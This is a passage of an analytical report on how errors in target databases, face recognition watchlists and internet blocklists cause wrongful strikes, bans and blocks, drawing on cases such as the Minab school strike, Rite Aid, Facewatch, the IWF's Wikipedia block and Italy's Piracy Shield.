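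It is not publicly known which of these, if either, happened with the school. Kaine describes "preselected lists of targets", and if the military had revalidated the building for years, it was a potential target long before Claude was in use. However, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was among them, whether Maven imported the DIA's code, whether it displayed the age of the intelligence, or whether anyone consulted Claude about this building.

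The officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed a common human mistake. They may be right, but they spoke in March, before the investigation had finished. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that month that CENTCOM had declined to say whether AI played a role.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. Both statements fit the public evidence. Palantir's defence is narrow, though, much like Flock's for its plate readers, because Maven could have worked as designed and still passed on a ten-year-old classification. Just Security argues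 that software in that position may have "laundered" the error, because an old code looks more trustworthy when it appears in a modern system's recommendation.

### A stale entry, skipped checks or too much speed?

The outdated entry is the best-supported explanation. Satellite images show that the building had changed, and the anonymous accounts agree that American data had not been updated. Without the wrong code, planners would have had no evident reason to target the school. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that CENTCOM would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran and that the lesson was to review such lists more often and more closely.

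People who work in targeting know that entries go out of date, which is why the checks exist. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. His first point seems a little harsh given the second, since a commander who orders a review may have too few trained people to do it well.

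Lack of time is a weaker excuse. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a fixed building with recent images, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one working week. The United States chose when to start the war, and officials had been developing targets in Iran for years. If CNN's sources are right about "expediency", commanders skipped a check that they probably had time for, at least for the first day's targets.

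That report also matters legally. Just Security argued early in the war that a mistake caused by old database entries would fall well short of the intent normally needed for a war crimes prosecution. It considered command responsibility unlikely without evidence that commanders "were specifically warned of the misclassification". CNN later reported evidence of a more general warning. The UN mission treated recklessness as enough. A charge of dereliction of duty under American military law, which does not require intent to hit a school, looks more realistic than a war crimes prosecution or a command responsibility case.

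AI's speed is the hardest explanation to test, because little is known about how planners used AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that officers have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, so mistakes will follow. Even if 99.9% of the entries behind 13,000 strikes were correct, 13 would be wrong.

For this strike, however, AI's speed was probably a contributing factor at most. The wrong code and the 2019 note both predate the use of Claude, and the building stood beside a real naval base that any planner would have wanted to hit early. A slower campaign might have left more time to notice the school, or it might only have delayed the bombing from the first day to later in the first week. The evidence best supports the view that an outdated entry caused the strike and that checks that might have stopped it were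 skipped. The ability to hit 1,000 targets in a day may have made skipping them more tempting.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A similar failure happened in 1999 without modern AI. During NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency as a target. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that officers had estimated the location of the headquarters from street addresses, using a method too inaccurate for bombing. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases that should have protected it still gave the old address.

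The Minab target entry was out of date, whereas the Belgrade entry was new but pointed to the wrong place, and the out-of-date record there was the one meant to prevent an attack. In both cases, reviewers compared records with other records. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who explained the Belgrade bombing to the Chinese government, called the database checks circular because they tested the target's coordinates against information derived from the same original mistake. Revalidating the Minab entry without a fresh look at the building would have had the same weakness.

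China never accepted that the bombing was an accident, but the United States published a detailed explanation within about ten weeks. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Nine months after Minab, the Pentagon has published no comparable account.

### Checking targets against public maps

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare each target entry with public sources such as Google Maps. If the database lists a building as a naval facility and the map labels it a school, the software would send the entry to a person for review. This check is useful mainly because the map is independent of the military's records, so it can reveal an error that those records share. It would very likely have flagged the building in Minab, where open mapping data already showed the building's conversion.

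Suppose, as an invented example, that 13 of the 13,000 targets are wrong, and that the check finds ten of them and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. Staff would have about 270 entries to examine instead of 13,000, which is manageable even for a military short of targeting specialists. The check would miss three wrong entries, perhaps because the maps were also out of date or had no label for the building.

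By the same figures, about 26 of every 27 flags would be false alarms, and busy commanders might learn to dismiss them. CNN's sources say commanders did more or less that with the warnings they already had. A map check would help much more if a flagged target could not go forward until a named officer had looked at current images and recorded a decision.

Iran could also exploit the check by labelling a missile store as a school, so a map label should trigger a review rather than automatically remove a target. The law of war already presumes that a school is civilian in cases of doubt, so requiring a review concedes little to an enemy that mislabels sites.

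After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced a programme of AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a move in the same direction. Palantir has also begun to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so do not get them. He is more concerned with whether anyone examines the results of a strike, since AI that copies existing procedures can repeat their false assumptions faster.

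After the Minab strike, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. In the third stage, analysts normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, which might have helped officers find other outdated entries while the bombing continued. CNN's sources said the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage as of early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation had replaced it. According to the sources, CENTCOM had given only a handful of officers access to what investigators learned from the people involved in the strike.

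## Face recognition watchlists in policing and shops

British police forces and shops now use face recognition watchlists widely, and some of the people on them have done nothing wrong. Officers could have checked the Minab entry by looking at a recent picture of the building, but a face recognition entry is mostly a picture itself. Comparing it with the person in front of the camera shows only that the two are the same person, not whether that person stole anything or is still wanted.

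### From photograph to alert

Enrolment is the step that adds a person to the list. A shop guard or police officer supplies a photograph, and software converts it into a face template, a string of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones from photographs of different people.

When someone walks past a camera, the software makes a template from the video and scores its similarity, s, to every entry on the list, L. It raises an alert if the highest score reaches a threshold:

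alert if max s(x, e) ≥ threshold, over all entries e in L

Here x is the face of a passer-by. Biometric Update reported in December 2024 that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used a threshold of 0.64. After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. According to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, the computer blurs everyone else's face and immediately deletes their biometric data.

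Each extra entry gives the software another chance to mistake a stranger for someone on the list. The National Physical Laboratory tested the technology with the Met and South Wales Police. At a match threshold of 0.6, it estimated one false alert for every 60,000 passers-by with 1,000 people on the list, and one for every 6,000 with 10,000 people. A force that widens its criteria for the list increases the risk of a false alert for everyone who walks past, even if every new entry is correct. As in sanctions screening, a higher threshold reduces that risk but misses more listed people.

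### Rite Aid's false matches

Shoppers who are thrown out usually can't tell what went wrong. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes how staff at a Budgens supermarket accused a woman of stealing "loads of meat" the week before, although she had not been there for months. The camera may have mistaken her for a thief on the list, which would be a match error that better software could help prevent. Or somebody may have enrolled her picture for another person's theft, which would be a list error that better software would not fix.

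The best-documented match errors in shops come from Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. The FTC (2023), the US consumer protection agency, made these allegations in a court complaint, which Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying them.

Rite Aid put people on its watchlist if it believed they had stolen or tried to steal, and added some people named in police notices. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The list grew to at least tens of thousands of people, and the company generally kept entries indefinitely. Staff took many of the pictures from security footage or on their phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video screen. Company policy called for even lighting, a neutral expression and both ears in view, but staff regularly enrolled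 blurred, badly lit or partly hidden faces.

Some of these entries caused false alerts across the country. Staff in the Bronx enrolled one person on 16 May 2020, and by July the entry had produced more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the chain's total for the period. Over 99% of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, always "Bad Match", but Rite Aid left the entry active.

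Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Staff generally could not see the similarity score, and most entries had no name they could check. Staff in one store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Staff in another called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched with a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". About 60% of the Rite Aid stores with face recognition were in areas where white people were not the largest group, but only about 20% of all Rite Aid stores were in those areas.

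These were match errors, but poor entries made many of them likely, as the truncated number plate did in Plymouth. Rite Aid could have stopped the Bronx entry's alerts by deleting one photograph. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner similarly advises shops that get a wrong match to consider a stricter threshold and to remove the enrolled photograph if its quality is too low. The FTC's case was almost entirely about mistaken identity, so it provides little evidence of how many enrolled people had stolen anything.

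The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years and set conditions for any later use:

- The company would need a "reasonable basis" for each enrolment.
- It would have to review the list at least monthly, and remove any picture linked to two or more false alerts and any entry made without a reasonable basis.
- It would have to tell people in writing that it was enrolling them, why, for how long and how to complain, unless safety or the nature of the incident prevented this.
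- It would have to acknowledge a complaint within seven days and answer it within another 30.

The monthly review would have caught the Bronx entry, provided staff recorded the bad matches. The complaints procedure is weaker for someone who should never have been enrolled. It requires the company to find out whether the alert was inaccurate and whether staff responded properly, but an alert that correctly identifies her is accurate in the ordinary sense. The written notice would help her more, because she would learn from it what the shop thinks she did. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban ended, so it never ran a face recognition list on these terms.

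### Danielle Horan and the shared shoplifting list

Facewatch, a British company, runs a watchlist for many retailers. Shops upload reports of suspected theft or violence, and moderators review the CCTV footage and witness accounts before flagging the suspect to participating stores, according to GB News.

In May 2025 the manager of a Home Bargains store in Salford told Danielle Horan, a regular customer, to leave. More than a week later, staff at her local branch refused to let her in while she was shopping with her mother. According to Saatchi and Quinn, in *High street chain apologises over facial recognition ban*, Horan contacted Facewatch, which asked for a photograph of her and then sent a report. The report said that she had left two packs of toilet paper, worth £10, in her trolley while paying for other things, but she had paid for the toilet paper too.

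The software had recognised Horan correctly. CCTV can show a customer taking toilet paper out of the shop in a trolley, but the till record shows whether she paid for it, and apparently nobody had checked that before listing her. Horan emailed the companies repeatedly, demanding that they look at the evidence. The ban was lifted three days later, after they investigated further, and Horan believes she would still be banned if she had sent fewer emails. Both companies apologised and blamed a staff error, and Home Bargains offered her a £100 voucher.

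Facewatch stressed that the error was human, happened in the store and had nothing to do with its technology, Asian Trader reported. This is a fair account of the software's role, but Facewatch also runs the list, and its moderators approved the entry if they followed their usual procedure.

SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes two cases that Facewatch also attributed to human error. In April 2025 staff at a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long that he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods. CCTV confirmed that on the visit in question he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. At a Sainsbury's in south London, the system flagged somebody else, but staff approached Warren Rajah, who was not on the list. To prove this, Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face.

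| Shopper | On the list? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Sara", a teenager, Home Bargains | No | The software mistook her for someone listed |
| Warren Rajah, Sainsbury's | No | Staff approached the wrong man after an alert |
| Danielle Horan, Home Bargains | Yes | The shop reported a theft that had not happened |
| Byron Long, B&M | Yes | The shop reported a theft that had not happened |

Sara's case comes from a briefing by Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. Of the four people, a better matcher would have helped only her.

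There is no public count of the people wrongly on the list. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports that the group had heard from 21 wrongly flagged shoppers in a year, but many others may not know whom to contact. A former security guard also said that shops had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". If that is right, some entries are cases of list capture by individual staff. This is one person's account, but relying on shop workers' reports makes such abuse easy.

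The criteria for listing people have also been a problem. Big Brother Watch's briefing says that Facewatch's earlier rules allowed shops to list people for begging and street drinking. Big Brother Watch's *Shops' use of live facial recognition* recounts that in March 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded that Facewatch had broken data protection law. Facewatch agreed to concentrate on repeat and serious offenders, and the regulator took no further action. Yet two years later Horan was on the list over a minor allegation involving £10 worth of toilet paper. Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone" after facial recognition* (2025) reports that a 64-year-old woman was on it over an even smaller allegation, involving less than £1 worth of paracetamol, which she denies stealing.

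Shops have good reasons to want the system. Facewatch told the BBC that violent and aggressive incidents towards staff fall by 30% to 50% in stores that use it, and Home Bargains reported a reduction of 36%. These are the companies' own figures, without a published comparison with similar stores. The public may also be more relaxed about it than campaigners suggest. When the BBC asked 50 Home Bargains customers, only five knew the store used Facewatch, but 40 were happy for it to scan their faces.

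A wrong entry may soon have worse consequences than a ban. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported a plan to notify police about four seconds after a listed person enters a store. This could bring help quickly when someone violent walks in, but it could also send police after someone like Horan based on a shop's unchecked report.

### *Bridges* and the "who question"

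The law is stricter for police lists, largely because of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff. He challenged South Wales Police over cameras it used in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arena in March 2018. He was not on the list and the police never spoke to him. He argued that scanning his face interfered with his right to a private life without a proper legal basis.

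The Court of Appeal agreed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). It found that the rules left individual officers "too much discretion" over whom to put on the list, which it called the "who question", and where to put the cameras, which it called the "where question".

According to one police document, the list could include people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three groups as objective, but said the last could in effect cover "anyone who is of interest to the police". Another of the force's documents left that group out.

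The force's operating procedure capped the list at 2,000 images, because of a contract, and set a maximum false alert rate of 1 in 1,000. It also required officers to consider image quality and to record their reasons for including people. None of these rules determined who belonged on the list. The category "other persons where intelligence is required" was so wide that it is hard to see how an entry could count as a list error, since the category set almost no test that an entry could fail.

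The ruling did not ban the technology. The judges thought the two uses that Bridges complained about were proportionate, and they left the police to write the new criteria. They also pointed to a government code of practice under which camera operators were already supposed to have a clear policy on who goes into a reference database and to assess regularly whether the data is fit for purpose. Breaking the code does not alone make a force liable, so its rule about checking lists is hard to enforce.

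Police policies now cover watchlists in more detail. The British Transport Police (2026) policy has a chapter of about eight pages on them. But detailed criteria can still be broad. National guidance from the College of Policing in 2022 allowed forces to list some victims and possible witnesses, as well as close associates of wanted people. The associates are similar to the "exceptions" on the US terrorist watchlist.

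### The Metropolitan Police's lists

The Met's watchlist policy covers people wanted by the courts or suspected of offences, people under bail conditions or court orders, missing people at risk, and people who may harm themselves or others. The force's lists have grown from about 7,300 people at Oxford Circus in February 2020 to more than 15,000 at many deployments in 2025.

Computer Weekly reported that officers create a new list less than 24 hours before each deployment and delete it immediately afterwards. This is a good defence against old copies like the one that led Ohio deputies to stop a rental car, but if the police record behind an entry is out of date, every new list will repeat the mistake.

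Deleting the lists also makes them harder to examine. When someone asked for the age, gender and ethnicity of the people on ten recent lists, the Metropolitan Police replied that it had deleted the details. By 2018, South Wales Police was recording the reference number of each person on a given day's list so that it could reconstruct the list if somebody later asked whether they had been on it.

Police argue that the technology finds people whom officers would otherwise miss. No officer can remember 15,000 faces. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than 3 million faces and made 962 arrests after alerts. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, received a two-year prison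 sentence. According to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it is not allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals.

The number of arrests is substantial, and some of the suspects were dangerous. The figures do not show how many of the suspects officers would have found anyway, or what the same officers could have achieved with other work. The Met also says crime fell in Croydon during the pilot, but the fall may have had other causes.

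Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers stopped in 2024 after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, have challenged the Met's rules in court. Computer Weekly reported that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, also argued that the Met's policy did not comply with the law. One possible remedy was to allow cameras only where specific intelligence suggested that a listed person would be. According to Computer Weekly, the Met's lawyers said this would "neuter the value of the technology", because its main purpose is to find people whose whereabouts are unknown.

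That is a reasonable description of how the Met uses its cameras, but the judges in *Bridges* thought a clear rule about who was on the list would often settle where the cameras should go, because police would put cameras where they expected to find those people. A list of 15,000 people from across a city gives police little guidance on which street to watch.

The case has not stopped the Met from expanding its use of face recognition. The Met announced in June 2026 that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, and by October it was planning permanent ones on Oxford Street for December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In November it began a trial of handheld face recognition with 100 officers, and Big Brother Watch (2026) objected. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025, but Parliament had not passed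 one by the June announcement. In the BBC's *Met to extend live facial recognition to West End*, Akiko Hart of the campaign group Liberty called for a pause until it did.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

The Met counted 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025, of which ten were false. The false alerts were about 0.0003% of the faces scanned, or 0.5% of all alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025) called disturbing. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, and the result also depends on where the police put the cameras, but it is still a good reason to keep testing.

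The Met counts an alert as false if the person is not the one on the list. If a court had withdrawn a man's warrant the previous week and the police record still showed it, an alert for him would count as correct. As with plate readers, the figures therefore don't measure whether the list is right. Neither does the "99.98 per cent accuracy" that Facewatch quoted to GB News, so Horan could be banned from two stores without lowering it.

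The outcomes of correct alerts come a little closer to testing whether the right people are on the list. Fewer than half of the Met's alerts led to an arrest, which Big Brother Watch (2025) takes as evidence that the cameras are not mainly finding serious wanted criminals. But an alert can end without an arrest even when the entry is right, because officers also stop people to check that they are obeying court conditions and let them go if they are. Other alerts may have involved people who should no longer have been on the list, and the total does not separate these cases from the others.

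The Met could separate them by recording why each correct alert ended without an arrest, including a category for entries that turned out to be wrong or out of date. These records would cover only people who walked past a camera, so someone would also need to check a sample of all entries against the case files. The Met could make that possible by keeping reference numbers, as South Wales Police did. The drawback is a lasting record of whom the police were looking for on a given day, although they already have files on most of these people.

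## Blocklists for websites, email and illegal images

Internet providers, mail servers and photo services use blocklists to stop illegal web pages, spam and images of child sexual abuse. They usually get these lists from someone else and apply them automatically. A company that receives a list of image fingerprints sees only strings of numbers, whereas a shop guard can look at the photograph behind a watchlist entry.

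### How a provider checks a list it did not write

In the simplest case, email, a mail server looks up the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, through the domain name system (DNS), which normally turns website names into IP addresses. If the sender is 192.0.2.25 and the blocklist operates at bl.example.org, the server reverses the four numbers and looks up 25.2.0.192.bl.example.org, without receiving the rest of the list. Word to the Wise's *List the world* (2018) explains that any answer means the sender is on the list, and no answer means it isn't.

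British internet providers get a list of web pages to block from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that collects reports of child abuse images. Checking the full address of every page customers requested would have been slow, so in 2008 many providers sent only traffic for sites with a listed page through a proxy, an intermediate machine that checked the full address and refused requests for listed pages.

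For images, the list contains hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and a perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. A service compares each upload with the list, L:

match if d(h(x), e) ≤ t, for any entry e in L

Here h(x) is the hash of the uploaded picture, d measures how far apart two hashes are, and t is the largest difference the service accepts as a match. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) coordinates the main American list. It began collecting hashes in the early 2000s and sped up after adopting a perceptual hash called PhotoDNA in 2008, according to *SoK*, a survey of content moderation on encrypted services (Scheffler and Mayer, 2023).

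The service can't easily check an entry in advance, because it has only the hash, not the picture. The hash of a political cartoon would look much like the others. But once a user uploads a matching file, a moderator can look at it before the company removes it or reports the user.

### The Wikipedia page

On 4 December 2008 someone reported a Wikipedia article to the IWF through its online form. The article was about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions, and included the album's original cover, which showed a naked young girl. The IWF judged the picture potentially illegal and listed the page. EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* (2008) reports that Wikipedia's administrators discovered the next day that six British providers were filtering their site.

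The block hid the article's text along with the picture, and it also stopped many people in Britain from editing any Wikipedia article. The providers were sending all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies, so thousands of people appeared to share a handful of IP addresses. Wikipedia's volunteers stop vandals by blocking their IP addresses, so blocking one vandal could now shut out everyone without an account who used the same provider. McIntyre (2008), in *Some thoughts on the IWF / Wikipedia debacle*, considered the effect on editing more significant than the loss of the page.

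The IWF removed the entry after five days. In a statement quoted in The Register (2008), it cited the context, the picture's age and its wide availability. Amazon's American site had shown it too. The IWF also admitted that its efforts to make such images less available "had the opposite effect", since the block had drawn attention to the picture.

Whether this was a list error depends on the test. The IWF never said the picture was lawful and still considered it potentially in breach of the Protection of Children Act 1978. By that criterion the entry was correct, and removing it created an omission. Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban* roughly agrees, calling the removal a mistake. The entry was an error only by the broader test the IWF used to remove it, when it also considered whether blocking would do any good. That test seems more sensible for a picture that had been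 in circulation for 32 years, but the IWF applied it only after the complaints. This was not drift, because neither the page nor the law had changed in those five days.

### Email blocklists that listed everyone

Volunteers or small companies run many email blocklists, and some eventually abandon them. SpamCannibal's operator did so without announcing it, and the domain registration expired in 2018. Speculators bought the domain and, as they usually do, set up a wildcard, a DNS setting that returns an answer for any name ending in that domain. Mail servers treat any answer from a blocklist as meaning "listed", so every sender they looked up on SpamCannibal appeared to be listed. Word to the Wise describes this as listing the entire internet. Spam Resource's *Dead DNSBLs* (2020) reports that two more lists began doing the same in 2020.

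The mail server in these cases works exactly as configured. An administrator once had good reason to trust the blocklist named in its configuration, but someone else now owns that name. This is list drift, and the stale entry is in the server's own short list of blocklists to consult. Similarly, an allowlist may still admit a web address after a stranger has bought it.

Some operators do it on purpose. The AHBL, a widely used list for over a decade, closed in 2014, but mail servers kept sending it queries. *Reminder*, a notice on a site that tracks blocklists, warned that the AHBL's publisher would make it list every address from 1 January 2015, so that any server still using it to reject mail would reject everything. This was list capture as defined here, because the publisher used the list to get rid of unwanted traffic instead of spam. It was fairly forgivable because there was public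 notice. It also didn't reduce the queries much, according to a post on CircleID by John Levine, who wrote the technical standard for these lists.

Senders often suffer, and they can't change the recipient's settings. On NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, one operator described waking up to many complaints about bounced mail. The blocklist responsible had closed in January 2018 and was marking every address as listed to force administrators to stop using it. Its lookup page still showed his address as not listed.

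Many mail servers avoid this by treating a listing as one sign of spam among several. Suppose a filter rejects mail that scores 5 points and a listing adds half a point. A dead list will then raise a legitimate newsletter's score from 4.8 to 5.3 and get it rejected, while most mail still gets through. Scoring limits the damage but also makes it last longer because, as Word to the Wise points out, nobody notices when a little-trusted list fails in this way.

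Levine's solution is for mail servers to test their blocklists automatically. By convention, every list has an entry for the address 127.0.0.2 and none for 127.0.0.1.

| Test address | Working list | List that has gone silent | List with a wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.2 | Answer | No answer | Answer |
| 127.0.0.1 | No answer | No answer | Answer |

A server that ran both tests daily could stop using a dead list within a day. The tests check only whether a list is still working, so they wouldn't reveal a wrong entry, or a new owner who kept the test entries but listed a competitor's mail server.

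### Piracy Shield and Google Drive

Italy's Piracy Shield is a platform for blocking illegal streams, mostly of football. The communications regulator, AGCOM, runs it using technology donated by Serie A, the top Italian league. Accredited rights holders submit a domain name or IP address in a "ticket", and internet providers have 30 minutes to block it. The deadline is short because blocking a stream after the match is useless, but it leaves little time to check the ticket.

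On the evening of 19 October 2024, the sports broadcaster DAZN submitted a blocking request that included a domain Google Drive depends on. Italian internet providers blocked the domain, along with a server that stores YouTube videos. Techdirt's *Italy's Piracy Shield Misfires, Blocks Google Drive In Anti-Piracy Blunder* (2024) says that much of Drive was unavailable in Italy for a few hours. TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Blackout in Italy After Another Major Anti-Piracy Blunder* notes that the domain name clearly identified both Google and Drive, so even a quick check should have prevented the block.

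This was a list error, since AGCOM itself said the ticket referred to Google Drive by mistake. AGCOM's *Diffida a DAZN e richiamo a tutti i soggetti obbligati* (2024) formally warned DAZN to be more careful with its requests and evidence. TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk* reported that the regulator also argued Google could have avoided the disruption by cooperating fully. Google could perhaps have done more to identify its important domains in advance, but a small business whose website shares an address with a pirate stream probably doesn't know that it should do the same.

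The same mistake blocked addresses belonging to Imperva, a security company that relays traffic for other websites. When customers try to reach a blocked site, their provider shows them a page explaining why. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll* also reports that the address of one such page had ended up on the blocklist. Those customers could reach neither the site nor the explanation, which for most people is the first step in seeking redress.

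Italy responded to such failures mainly by expanding the system. *piracy shield*, a series of Techdirt posts by Masnick and Moody, reports a "massive extension" of its powers in 2025 and cites academic research from the end of that year on the harm it does. By October 2026 the system had blocked more than 121,000 domains and 20,000 IP addresses, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026).

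AGCOM also fined Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for millions of websites, €14 million. A court in Rome upheld the fine in July 2026, and Cloudflare plans to appeal. Radiocor's *Piracy Shield* quotes Cloudflare's reply that private companies can now block legitimate content with no meaningful checks and no right of appeal. Cloudflare particularly objects to including VPNs and public DNS services. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the Drive ticket supports its complaint about checks.

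### Spain's match-day blocks

Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked IP addresses during football matches at the request of the league, LaLiga, with a court's permission. Thousands of unrelated websites can share one IP address through a company such as Cloudflare. Stan (2026), in *Spain's LALIGA blocks knocked out 500,000+ websites*, reports that a study by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, found that the blocks affected more than half a million legitimate sites, including those of Amnesty and Greenpeace.

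These entries have the same fault as the truncated number plate in Plymouth. A blocked address may really carry a pirate stream, so the entry can meet the list's criterion, but it also matches many sites unrelated to football. When a provider refuses a request for Greenpeace's site because of an entry about a pirate, that is a match error, and it was certain to happen once the list identified pirates by shared addresses. ADSLZone's *La piratería no entiende de fronteras y nuestra respuesta tampoco* (2026) contrasts these cuts with LaLiga's blocking of 2,715 pirate domains, which is more precise. Even domains are not always precise enough, since Italy blocked one that all Google Drive users share.

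Blocks in Spain have less time to go out of date, because they apply only while matches are on. If a block stays in place longer, the pirate may move on and the hosting company may rent the still-blocked address to somebody else.

Nobody in Spain has accepted responsibility for blocking unrelated sites. Cloudflare took its case to the Constitutional Court (Pastor, 2025, *Los bloqueos de IP de LaLiga amenazan la próxima temporada*). By June 2026, Congress wanted to ban the blocks (Bustos, 2026, *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial*). The blocks resumed anyway with the new season, and in September Bustos (2026), in *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos*, described both the government and the judiciary as refusing responsibility.

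In December Proton, a Swiss encrypted email provider, said that its logo appeared in 217,081 of LaLiga's records. El Folio's *Proton denuncia 217.000 entradas de LaLiga, incluido su logo* (2026) reported that LaLiga denied this and said the courts support its measures.

### Why lists of abuse images are secret

Hash lists should drift less than lists of websites, because a hash always identifies the same picture even though the content at a web address can change. Their main weakness is secrecy, which makes errors or capture very hard to detect.

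There are strong reasons to keep these lists secret. Publishing a list of pages would create a directory of child abuse images, and publishing a list of hashes would let offenders test their own collections and alter any picture that matched. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two technical directors in British intelligence, warns that a hash list stored on users' devices might leak and that, if the hash function were weak, someone could partly reconstruct the images. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) examines attacks of this kind.

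Mistakes are also harder to find when a list is secret. In 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the Australian regulator's blocklist, and readers found a Queensland dentist's website on it. The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, said criminals had hacked the site and put illegal material there. The original entry was therefore probably correct, but the public could question whether it was still needed only because of the leak, which also exposed the addresses of real abuse material. The case for secrecy is much weaker for lists of pirate streams, because a leak would mostly help people watch pirated football matches.

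### Apple's two-jurisdiction rule

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known abuse images among the photographs people upload to iCloud, its storage service. Apple wanted to do this without examining everyone's photographs on its own computers. That would have let Apple encrypt the photographs so that it couldn't read them.

An iPhone would compute a hash of each photograph and combine it with an encrypted copy of the list to produce a "voucher", which it would send to Apple. The phone wouldn't learn which photographs matched. Educated Guesswork explains that Apple could open a voucher's outer layer only if the photograph matched, and the inner layer only once the account had enough matches. Apple planned to set that number at about 30. Staff would look at the matches before reporting anyone.

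This design keeps the list secret from users, so Apple needed another way to stop a government from adding pictures of its opponents. It promised to use only hashes that at least two child safety organisations, in separate jurisdictions and not under the same government, had each submitted. If A and B are the hashes from two such organisations, then:

L = A ∩ B

If a government forced one organisation to add a photograph of a protest, phones would not look for it, because it would not be on the other organisation's list. Requiring a hash to be on both lists also causes more omissions. If A has 100,000 hashes and B has 80,000, with 50,000 in common, phones would look for those 50,000 and ignore the 80,000 that are on only one list.

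The rule is a good defence against capture by a single government. It is weaker against honest mistakes, because child safety organisations share hashes with each other. If one organisation copies a wrong entry from another and then submits it, the second submission is not evidence that the entry is correct. The database checks before the Belgrade bombing had a similar flaw, because they compared a mistake with the same mistake. Two cooperating governments could also get round the rule, and a government could try to make Apple drop it, though Apple said it would refuse.

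Users would have had to take nearly all of this on trust. Apple planned to publish a single hash of the whole encrypted list so that people could check that they all had the same one. That would have exposed a special list on one dissident's phone, but not a wrong entry in the list everyone received. Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) argued that neither users nor the public could verify what Apple would scan for. The matching software cannot tell a wrong entry from a correct one either, because, as Educated Guesswork points out, the entries are "just images" to the system.

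Scheffler and Mayer note that some people welcomed the plan as a breakthrough, and that police and child safety groups had wanted companies to hold back end-to-end encryption until they could detect abuse images despite it. But civil liberties groups feared that governments would demand searches for other material. Experts also found technical flaws, and within two weeks of the announcement researchers had produced different pictures with the same hash.

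Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, it said that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance. That objection applies however carefully a company compiles its list, so improving the two-jurisdiction rule would probably not have saved the plan.

### Proving things about a list nobody can see

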